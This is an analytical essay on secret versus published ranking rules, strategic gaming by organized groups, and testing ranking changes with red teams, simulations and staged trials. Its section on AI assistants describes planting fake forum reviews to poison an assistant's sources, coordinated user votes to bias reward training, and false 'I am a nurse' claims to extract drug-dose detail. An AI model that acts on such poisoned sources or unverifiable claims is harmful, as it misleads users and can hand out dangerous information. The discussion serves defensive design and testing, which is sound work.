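Companies often keep ranking rules secret because they expect people to exploit whatever they publish. When X released its feed code in January 2026, it left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The argument for secrecy has three premises:

1. Organized groups exploit what they know about a rule.
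2. Keeping the rule secret limits what they know.
3. Secrecy costs the company and its honest users less than the exploitation it prevents.

In the Kenyan phone experiment, revealing the decision rule made standard models perform much worse, which is good evidence that people exploit what they know about a rule. Performance fell far less for a model designed with gaming in mind, so a company has less need for secrecy if its signals are hard to fake.

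People also act on guesses. After X's January release, a post claiming that X rewards users who "raise the vibrations of X" got more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from the published code. Secrecy didn't stop people from adapting, but it probably made much of their effort useless, which helps against spammers but also hurts charities.

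### What outsiders find out anyway

Suppose a platform hides a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1. A group that can submit test posts tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, and after seven tries knows the cut-off to within 0.01. Real systems combine many signals, and Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer typically needed thousands of tests. An organization with many accounts can run that many tests, but a lone user can't.

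Groups can also pool results they already have. A marketing agency with 300 clients sees how 300 sites fare after each update, which tells it more than a volunteer can learn from one site. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with a secret scoring formula. Campaigners asked the public to donate their records so that the campaign could reconstruct the formula.

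Secrets also leak. Around 13 March 2024, an automated tool at Google published internal documentation about Search on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Google tried to correct the mistake on 7 May, but people had already copied the files, according to Tech Newsday's *Google’s search secrets are accidentally leaked* (2024). On 5 May, Rand Fishkin, a well-known writer on search marketing, received an email from someone who claimed to have the documents, as he recounts on the site of his company, SparkToro. Most site owners could not have heard of the leak until late May, when specialists began to discuss it in public.

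The files described more than 14,000 attributes that Google might use in ranking, but not how much weight each one had. ProMarket compares them to a list of ingredients without the recipe. Google confirmed that the files were authentic and warned that some might be outdated or incomplete.

The leak's timing makes it hard to use as a test of whether secrecy protects rankings. Google had announced a core update and new spam policies eight days before the files appeared, and it began enforcing its site reputation policy the day Fishkin received the email. Any rise or fall in spam that spring could be due to these changes rather than the leak.

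### When hiding a rule hurts its owner

In the basic classification game, the owner of a rule publishes it and people respond. Ghalme and colleagues study a version in which the rule is secret and people estimate it from a sample of other people's results. They define the price of opacity as the owner's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public. If the price is positive, the owner would have had a lower error rate by publishing the rule.

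The earlier example of an institution that wants candidates of quality 0.6 or more shows how this can happen. Candidates will fake up to 0.2 points of quality, so the institution sets its bar at 0.8, and everyone from 0.6 up can reach it. Suppose instead that it hides the bar and candidates guess that it is 0.78. Everyone from 0.58 to 0.78 fakes a score of 0.78, because going higher takes more effort. Those between 0.78 and 0.8 think they are already safe and do nothing. The institution rejects both groups, including every qualified candidate below 0.8.

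The table shows the share of wrong decisions for this bar and for a bar of 0.6, which is not adjusted for faking. As before, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Bar | Public | Secret, guess 0.02 too low | Secret, guess 0.02 too high | Secret, nobody fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

If the bar is 0.8, a guess of 0.78 is wrong about only the 2% of people who score between the two, but it changes the outcome for 20%. Ghalme and colleagues use the term "enlargement set" for the people whose outcome changes, and prove that everyone in it would have been accepted under the public rule but is rejected under the secret one.

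The price of opacity is therefore positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the public rule's error rate. For example, if the public rule makes 5% errors and the set contains 12% of people, at most 5% of people are both in the set and unqualified. Secrecy corrects at most those mistakes, but it also rejects the qualified people in the set, who are at least 7% of all people.

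The researchers tested this with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending site, using simulated applicants who learned the rule from samples. When the applicants saw few results, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 results each, secrecy still reduced accuracy by about 4 points, because many applicants changed their applications in the right direction but not quite enough to reach the threshold.

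With small samples, secrecy also led the lender to refuse about half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a public rule. One simulated applicant would have been approved without changing anything. But the lender had refused nearly all of the applicant's contacts, so the applicant misjudged the rule, changed the application and was refused.

The harm is therefore greatest for people with few connections. An organized group is more like the applicant who has seen 4,096 results, so a secret rule can give it an advantage over honest people who act alone. This is a strong objection to the premise that secrecy does little harm to honest users.

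### When secrecy works

If a company raises its bar because it expects qualified people to raise their scores, those people need to know where the bar is. Secrecy suits a company that hasn't raised its bar for this reason. In the table, hiding the 0.6 bar eliminates the errors if nobody fakes or if people aim slightly too low. But a group that aims slightly too high gains almost as much as it would under a public rule, so secrecy protects the company only while outsiders know little about the bar.

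Ghalme and colleagues' result also depends on qualified people having to change something. A spam filter shouldn't require honest senders to rewrite their mail, so hiding its details need not mislead them in this way. An owner who can predict how people will misjudge a secret rule can also design the rule with those misjudgements in mind, but few companies are likely to know that much about their users.

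Other papers study partial disclosure. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), the owner releases true but incomplete information about the rule. This can make the owner's decisions more accurate if the information is enough to help qualified people pass but not unqualified people. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) assumes that people prepare for the worst rule consistent with what they know, and also finds that intermediate ambiguity works best. The right amount depends on what people already know and how hard it is for them to fake, and a platform would have to measure both.

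Secrecy also may not help when the owner changes the rule often. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. If the weight on older rules declines by a factor of γ, hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the owner's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the bound is ten times as high. The bound describes the worst case, so secrecy may hurt a typical platform much less.

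### What X's code revealed

X has the longest public record of what happens when a company publishes parts of a feed's code. The 2023 release left out key parameters and all the data, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, but an accompanying file gave some weights. A reply counted as much as 27 retweets, or 75 if the post's author answered it.

Outsiders used X's early code to raise questions the company might have preferred to avoid. The social scientist Gregor Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. Wiedemann considers the January 2026 version less transparent, because a neural network now does most of the selection and any bias would be harder to see. Researchers also lacked the trained model and its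 training data, so they couldn't reproduce the feed from the code.

Outdated disclosures can mislead people. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the company had changed the 2023 weights soon after publishing them, and warned that the table would be useful only if the company kept it current. Musk had promised regular updates, but Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) reports that they never came. By August 2026 a predicted reply was worth only 5 reposts, so anyone still using the 2023 figure would have overvalued replies more than fivefold.

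The August release restored the weights and explained some of them. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes a note that X added the next day, after people misread the large penalty for reports. According to X, a negative reaction affects ranking only if the person saw the post in the home feed, and it mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. Members of a chat group who open a link and report the post should therefore have little effect on its rank, although their complaints can still reach moderators. Knowing this helps people who fear such attacks and might discourage some attackers.

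Antipov also found a boost that gives little-seen posts by small accounts a chance to appear around 15th or 16th place in a feed. Knowing this can help a newcomer, but it can also help someone who runs hundreds of small accounts.

Reading the code used to require an engineer, which gave well-funded groups an advantage. Mick now uses an AI model to read every release, including one in December with 15,000 new lines. That release stopped X's spam labels from applying when people answer someone who replied to them, so honest users can now hold a conversation without worrying about being labeled.

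The same release contained a penalty that X had built but not switched on. It would cut the score of a post shown to strangers by 70% if the post had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. A group could learn to stay below that threshold before the penalty took effect.

It is still hard to tell whether X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish everything after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that it matched the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release still left out the tools that use Grok to find posts that may break the rules. X argued that describing these tools would help people evade them, as Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public* reports.

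### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to tell users, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. Platforms must also give reasons to a user whose post they remove or demote, unless the post is deceptive commercial content sent in bulk.

The largest platforms must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators on request, and give approved researchers access to data. The law doesn't require any of them to publish source code or exact weights.

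In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million for transparency failures: misleading blue ticks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* suggests that X published its feed code the following month partly to answer such criticism, but publishing it addressed none of these failures.

### Which parts to publish

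The case for publishing the system's goal is the strongest. Organized groups gain little from it, since they can already see which posts succeed. European parties worked out that Facebook's new ranking favoured attacks even though they did not have its formula. Everyone else gains a standard for judging the system. If the stated goal is "meaningful" interaction, people can ask whether the feed delivers it.

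Companies should also publish the signals that honest people can raise by improving what they offer. For example, a site owner who knows that original reporting counts can do more of it. Ghalme and colleagues' result applies most directly to these signals, since hiding them makes qualified people fall short of the threshold. The case for publishing is weaker for signals that people can raise only by faking.

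The evidence on publishing weights is mixed. Marketers circulated advice about copied links on the day X revealed their weight, but nobody has shown how much behaviour changed. The Kenyan experiment suggests that a company loses only a little by publishing its weights if it chose them with faking in mind. If it didn't, groups can use the published weights to decide where to spend their money.

With data, outsiders can check claims that they can't settle from code alone. Community Notes publishes its ratings as well as its code, which let researchers find a way to fake agreement and measure it. X has since added a safeguard. Most feed data are more private than ratings of notes, so it is better to give approved researchers access than to release the data to everyone.

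The case for secrecy is strongest for detection methods, such as the exact thresholds and features that mark an account as fake. Honest users don't need these details to behave well. Secrecy also forces a group to run its tests on the platform, where the company may notice them.

Wrongly flagged users still need to know they were flagged. X is testing a file that lists the labels it applied to a user's account and posts over the past month, without revealing how the detectors work. Only some accounts that are at least a year old can download it. According to Slashdot, the file gives aggregate figures. This makes it harder for a spammer to learn which wording triggered a label, but it may also leave an honest user unable to tell which post to appeal.

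## How to change an objective when groups will respond

Suppose a social platform wants more conversation, so it plans to raise the value of a comment in its ranking from 1 point to 30 and keep a like at 1. Its engineers can easily work out which posts would rise if everyone kept behaving as before. Finding out which posts will rise once marketers, political parties and spammers adapt takes more preparation and a different kind of trial. The platform also needs to decide in advance what would make it undo the change.

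### Pricing each signal

Designers can start by listing who gains from the change, which here would include people who start arguments, pages that solicit replies and sellers of fake comments. They then look for the cheapest way each group could produce the signal. Suppose a fake like costs $0.01 and a fake comment $0.05.

| Signal | Price of a fake | Points per dollar before | Points per dollar after |
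|---|---|---|---|
| Like | $0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| Comment | $0.05 | 20 | 600 |

After the change, a buyer gets more points by spending on comments instead of likes, and a dollar buys 600 points instead of 100. If a comment counted for 5 points, a dollar would buy 100 points whether it was spent on likes or comments, so any weight above 5 makes the feed cheaper to manipulate.

The result depends heavily on prices. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which follows the market for fake accounts, cites research from 2022–23 in which €10 bought 10,000 likes or 200 comments, making a comment 50 times as expensive as a like. Even if a comment earned 30 points and a like only one, a euro would have bought more points through likes (1,000) than through comments (600). Designers therefore need current prices for their own platform. Some are public. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price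 of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the index tracks what it costs to verify a fake account on more than 500 sites.

Estimates of what fake engagement costs should also account for how long it lasts. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, bought engagement on seven platforms for a NATO-accredited research centre. After four weeks, 43% of the engagement they bought on X was still online, compared with 84% on Instagram. If 43% of comments survive, comments bought for 5 cents each cost about 12 cents per surviving comment. But sellers delivered about three quarters of the orders within 72 hours, and a ranker that rewards early comments will have promoted the post before the platform removes them.

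Market prices don't apply to groups that don't need to buy anything. Party volunteers comment for free, and an insult draws comments from real opponents, so a party can raise its score by writing a nastier post. To estimate how hard it is for people to change their behaviour, a company can pay them to change it and measure how much they do. Björkegren and colleagues did this in their Kenyan phone study, with randomly assigned rewards for one habit at a time. For each extra cent per action, participants sent about 25 more texts a week, but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Before measuring anything, they held focus groups to find the easiest ways to fake each habit, and discussed such methods with every participant. Otherwise the habits would have seemed harder to fake than they would be once people had learned the tricks.

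Using people's guesses to estimate how hard each signal is to manipulate is cheaper than measuring it. A survey of 177 people, from academics to online gig workers, produced estimates that had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty. The guesses were too low overall, but they would have given a designer a fair idea of which signals to distrust.

Designers can keep a signal that is easy to fake and give it less weight. In the Kenyan rule for guessing who earns a high income, accounting for how hard each signal is to fake cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters and the weight on outgoing calls by 13%. Across all the predicted traits, the adjusted rules did slightly worse than the unadjusted ones on data that nobody had manipulated, with an average error of $3.75 against $3.70. When participants knew the rules, the adjusted ones did better, with an error of $4.31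 against $4.93. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revised version of the study, puts the loss from disclosing an adjusted rule at 9.3%, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, slightly above the earlier estimate of 8%.

### Attacking the proposal before launch

Designers can price only the attacks they have thought of. To find others, a company can hire a red team, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. It might give them a copy of the ranker and ask them to get a worthless post into the top ten under both the old and the new formula. If that costs $40 under the old formula and $7 under the new one, the company learns before any user is affected that the new formula is cheaper to manipulate.

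The team should also test how easily it can get accounts, because that affects the price of every signal. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues automated registering fake accounts, TikTok and YouTube let their software through without a CAPTCHA, while Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately.

Language models can play the attackers far more often than people can. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of ranking contests, much like *LEMSS*, in which researchers can save a contest after several rounds and continue it from the same point under different conditions. A company could use this to compare how the same publishers respond to its old and new rankers. But the choice of model matters so much in these contests that a difference between two simulated rankings may not hold when other models, or people, play the publishers.

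The agents should also be trained before the test. In *RLRF*, publishers trained against one ranker did well against others too. A real group may keep much of its skill when a platform replaces its ranker, so a test against untrained agents would be too easy.

Other simulators model a whole platform. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the platform's policies from its simulated users and videos, so researchers can replace one ranking rule and hold everything else fixed. That is hard on a live site, where other product changes happen at the same time. For *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 simulated users on data from X and Weibo, then had an algorithm adjust the platform's policy to get the best results in the simulation. These simulated users represent ordinary people rather than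 groups with a reason to defeat the policy. As Goodhart's law suggests, the algorithm may also learn to exploit quirks of the simulated users, which would improve results in the simulation without improving the policy for real users.

A simulation of an organized group needs to let the group change its tactics. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) models an influence operation, but a random draw determines which actions the agents take, and the language model only writes the content. Half of each agent's recommendations come from accounts it follows, and the rest come from randomly chosen strangers. The simulated operators can't switch from likes to comments when comments count for more, so a platform would have to modify the simulation before using it to test a new weight.

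Simulated people can also behave differently for trivial reasons. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The researchers described the same strategic character in prose, in a list or in a table. Changing only the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point. Ye and colleagues argue that claims about policies need the strictest checks, because companies and governments may act on them.

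Simulated users also tend to be too agreeable and too alike. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that they often drift towards consensus in discussions where real users would keep fighting, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites evidence that they converge on an "average persona". Organized groups behave very differently from the average user. A review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that researchers still do too little to validate such simulations. Designers learn much more when simulated attackers beat a proposed ranking, which gives a human red team a lead to check, than when the attackers fail.

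### Trials that producers notice

Platforms usually test a change by giving the new version to a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, and comparing them with everyone else. This works well for measuring how viewers react to existing posts but badly for measuring how producers react, because nearly all of the producers' audience still has the old ranking.

Suppose a publisher's posts get 100,000 views a day. A more provocative style would get 50% more views from people on the new ranking and 10% fewer from people on the old one.

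| Share of viewers on the new ranking | Views gained | Views lost | Net effect of switching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 9,900 | −9,400 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 9,000 | −4,000 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 5,000 | +20,000 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0 | +50,000 |

The publisher has no reason to change until about 17% of viewers are on the new ranking. A trial on 1% of viewers would show no increase in provocation, so the platform might launch a ranking that rewards provocation.

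Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the resulting error as the effect measured in the trial minus the effect of a full launch. They work at the games platform Roblox and give two examples. A new thumbnail format showed no significant effect in trials but a consistent improvement in analyses after launch, possibly because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Changes to ranking weights also did better after launch than in trials. The paper gives no figures for either case, and other things may have changed between the trial and the launch.

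Zheng and Zhao conclude that small trials often favour the existing system. That is plausible when creators respond by improving their work, as with the thumbnails. When creators respond with bait, small trials instead make the new system look better than it is.

**Trials on creators.** A platform can instead apply the new ranking to the posts of randomly chosen creators, for every viewer. Those creators face the full incentive, but they compete with the others for the same slots. If the platform boosts a tenth of creators, they gain views at the expense of the rest, while boosting everyone would leave the average creator's views unchanged. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) tries to correct for this by modelling how creators compete for exposure. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023)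 deals with the practical difficulty of merging posts ranked by two different models into one list for each viewer.

**Isolated markets.** To avoid the competition, a platform can divide both creators and viewers into separate groups, and show each group of viewers only the work of the matching creators. This costs more than it appears to. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, ran such a trial at Snap without changing the ranking at all. With 10% of viewers in the group, reducing the creators available to them from 70% to 10% cut the time they spent on new content from unfamiliar creators by 12.3%. A smaller group, with 2% of both, lost 29.8%. (The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.)

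The viewers lost out because the best of a few candidates is usually worse than the best of many. Shen and colleagues show that a bigger platform doesn't necessarily solve this. If exceptionally good matches are common enough that match quality has a heavy tail, keeping a share *p* of creators reduces the expected quality of the best match by about

*L* = 1 − *p*^(1/α)

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 10, say, keeping a tenth of the creators costs 21%, however large the platform is. With a thinner, exponential tail the loss would be 16% for a million candidates and 11% for a billion. They recommend estimating the loss before launch and choosing another design if it is too high. There is a further problem with organized groups, which may have members on both sides of the divide who can compare notes.

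**Regional trials.** Changing the ranking for a whole country leaves viewers with a full choice of local content, and the country's parties and newspapers mostly write for people who live there. The drawback is that there are few countries to compare. If a platform picks three out of six at random, there are only 20 possible choices, so even the most extreme result would occur 1 time in 20 if the change had no effect. An election in one of the countries could also outweigh every other influence on the result. Google created a nonrandom comparison of this kind when it stopped applying its site reputation penalties in the European Economic Area but kept them elsewhere.

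**Staged trials.** Zheng and Zhao suggest raising the share of users who get the change in steps, including one at 50%. If the measured effect grows with the share, people are probably adapting. Each step has to last long enough for them to adapt. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a live test in which the effect on the number of popular creators active each day went from −0.2% in the first week to 0.24% in the second and 0.48% in the third. According to the paper, three weeks may have been too short.

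A regional trial followed by a staged launch seems best for the comment change, since parties and publishers would have good reason to respond. Whichever design it uses, the platform should sample everything producers post, as Batorski did for the Polish parties, as well as what viewers see.

### Measures the ranker does not optimize

The new ranking will almost certainly produce more comments, so a rise in comments is weak evidence that it worked. Facebook made this mistake when it judged a proposed fix to its 2018 ranking partly by the measure that had caused the problem.

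The platform can survey people about whether their time on the site was worthwhile. It should choose whom to ask at random, so that a group can't flood the survey with its own members. To reliably detect a fall from 60% to 58% in the share who say yes, it would need about 9,500 answers from people on each ranking. If engineers later train the ranker to predict survey answers, the survey stops being an independent check and the platform needs another one.

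People often can't judge accuracy or spot manipulation, so experts should also examine a random sample of highly ranked posts. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre, runs an outside audit of this kind by buying fake engagement each year and checking how much stays online. In an early round, four in five purchased items were still online after four weeks. Repeating the exercise has given the centre a record that no platform controls.

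The choice of measure also mattered in the 2025 round. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the fake accounts that the researchers had identified, the highest share of the seven platforms. But 70% of the fake engagement stayed up, so posts kept most of the benefit their owners had paid for. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts that the researchers reported to it, but not from the others. An auditor should therefore keep part of the sample secret, or the company may fix only the cases it knows will be checked.

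**When to reverse.** The platform should write down what would make it restore the old weight before it has results to defend. For the comment change, it might do so if the share of people who call their time worthwhile falls by 2 percentage points in two successive surveys, or if reviewers twice find that more than 15% of top posts are bait. Requiring the result twice prevents many false alarms. If ten measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. If a measure counts only when it crosses its threshold twice in a row, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Someone outside the team that gets credit for the extra comments should decide.

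The case for such conditions is based more on reasoning than on evidence from platforms. After a reversal, groups will still have the accounts they bought and the methods they learned. Announcing that the change may be temporary also gives producers less reason to adapt, so the trial would show less of the behaviour it was meant to reveal.

### Stability, several signals and chance

Frequently changing what a live ranking rewards can make a trick obsolete before it earns back its cost, but everyone else also has to spend time or money adapting. Suppose an agency spends $9,000 working out each new ranking and splits the cost among 300 clients, while a shop owner who does it alone loses $500 worth of time. With monthly updates, each client pays $360 a year and the shop owner loses $6,000 worth of time. Frequent updates can therefore strengthen the organized groups they are aimed at.

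Retraining on recent data can also undo a careful design. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* studies designers who commit to giving manipulable data less weight than the data seem to justify. Suppose a signal equals quality plus gaming, people game in proportion to the signal's weight, and their ability to game varies as much as quality does. A weight of 0.59 then gives the smallest average squared error. People game relatively little at that weight, so an analyst who takes the data at face value would recommend raising it to 0.74, without accounting for the extra gaming this would cause. If the company keeps retraining this way, the weight settles at 0.68, where the average squared error is 10% above the minimum.

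A sensible compromise is to change the objective rarely but update the methods for detecting fakes often, since honest users have to adjust when the objective changes but seldom when detection does.

Adding signals helps only if the formula combines them in the right way. If it adds their points together, a group can buy whichever signal is cheapest, so each extra signal may give it a cheaper option. In the example, 600 points cost $6 in likes or $1 in comments. If the platform instead scored each post by the lower of its two totals, a group would have to buy both to score 600, for $7. But an honest photograph that thousands of people like and nobody discusses would rank low. Requiring several signals suits decisions where honest candidates normally have all of them, such as deciding whether an account can vote based on its age, verification and activity.

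Randomness is more useful for deciding whose votes to count or which accounts to inspect than for setting weights. If the platform chooses votes or accounts at random, a group can't predict where it will look and concentrate its effort there. But suppose the platform set the weight of a comment to either 30 or 1 each morning, with equal probability. A group that buys comments every day would get the same average return as from a fixed weight of 15.5, and honest creators would have good and bad days for no reason they could see.

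### Changing an AI assistant

A company can change the sources an AI assistant uses, the reward that trains it, or the written policy on how it should behave, and each change gives outsiders something different to exploit.

If an AI assistant starts to favour first-hand forum reviews when it chooses sources, sellers have more to gain from planting fake ones. Fake posts are also cheap, and the vendor that Liu and colleagues hired published 13 for $14. A red team can add marked posts to a private copy of the search index and count how often the marks appear in answers under the old and new rules. The company would learn little about how sellers respond from a trial on 1% of users, because sellers would still be writing for the other 99%. It could instead apply the new rule to all questions about kitchen appliances, for example, and keep the old rule for garden tools. Appliance makers would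 then have the full incentive to plant reviews, and experts could compare the accuracy of answers on the two subjects before and after the change.

If the company gives users' approval more weight in training, groups can respond by voting, which takes almost no effort. A trial on 1% of users would include on average only four members of a group of 400. The group's share of the votes would be the same as at full scale, but a model may need a certain number of examples before it learns a false claim, and four members' votes could be too few even if 400 would be enough. Engineers can test for this by adding simulated votes to a copy of the training data, in the numbers they expect after a full launch. Experts whose ratings never enter the training data should judge the result.

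Changes to the behaviour policy often rely on what users say about themselves. Suppose the assistant gives more detailed information about drug doses to people who say they are nurses. Anyone can easily say this, so designers should assume that everyone who wants the information will, and decide on that basis whether the policy is acceptable. A small trial is more informative here than for a feed, because someone who lies to the assistant gets the whole benefit in their own conversation. The trial will still underestimate how many people will lie if, once everyone has the new version, users share the wording that works.

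A company can quickly restore an old source rule or policy text. To undo a change in the reward, it may have to retrain the model or return to an older one and lose other improvements. Changes to the reward therefore deserve the most testing before launch.

### Objections

Pricing signals may take days, but a regional trial can take months, and in the meantime the old objective keeps causing the harm that made the company want to replace it. In an emergency, a company could make a narrow change immediately, give it an end date, and test it before deciding whether to keep it. The delay is easier to justify for a new objective than for a small change in a weight, because more people will reorganize their work around a new objective.

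Measures against gaming can also hurt honest users. If designers keep the weight of comments low because comments are easy to fake, posts that earn real discussion lose rank. Allowing for an average amount of gaming is also unfair, because some people can game more easily than others. In Kenya, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to manipulate their phone habits as someone at the 10th percentile. Trials can make things worse for users too, as they did for viewers in Snap's isolated groups.

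A company may also dislike the results of its independent measures. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, argued in a review of 2025 that firms that build AI tools also write and enforce the rules for them, and that business needs "will always win out". Facebook did stop rewarding angry reactions, so "always" is too strong, but the repair it refused to extend suggests that commercial pressure is real. Reversal conditions are easier to ignore if only the company knows them, so it should give them to an outside auditor, who can say publicly whether the company kept to them.

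Some adaptations will surprise everyone, because a red team of ten people working for a month can't try everything that thousands of motivated people will try over several years. Twitter's engineers might have correctly estimated what fake posts cost to make and still missed that operators could delete them before anyone noticed. A company can at least stop such tricks sooner by keeping the old ranker ready to run and paying people to look for new tricks after the launch.
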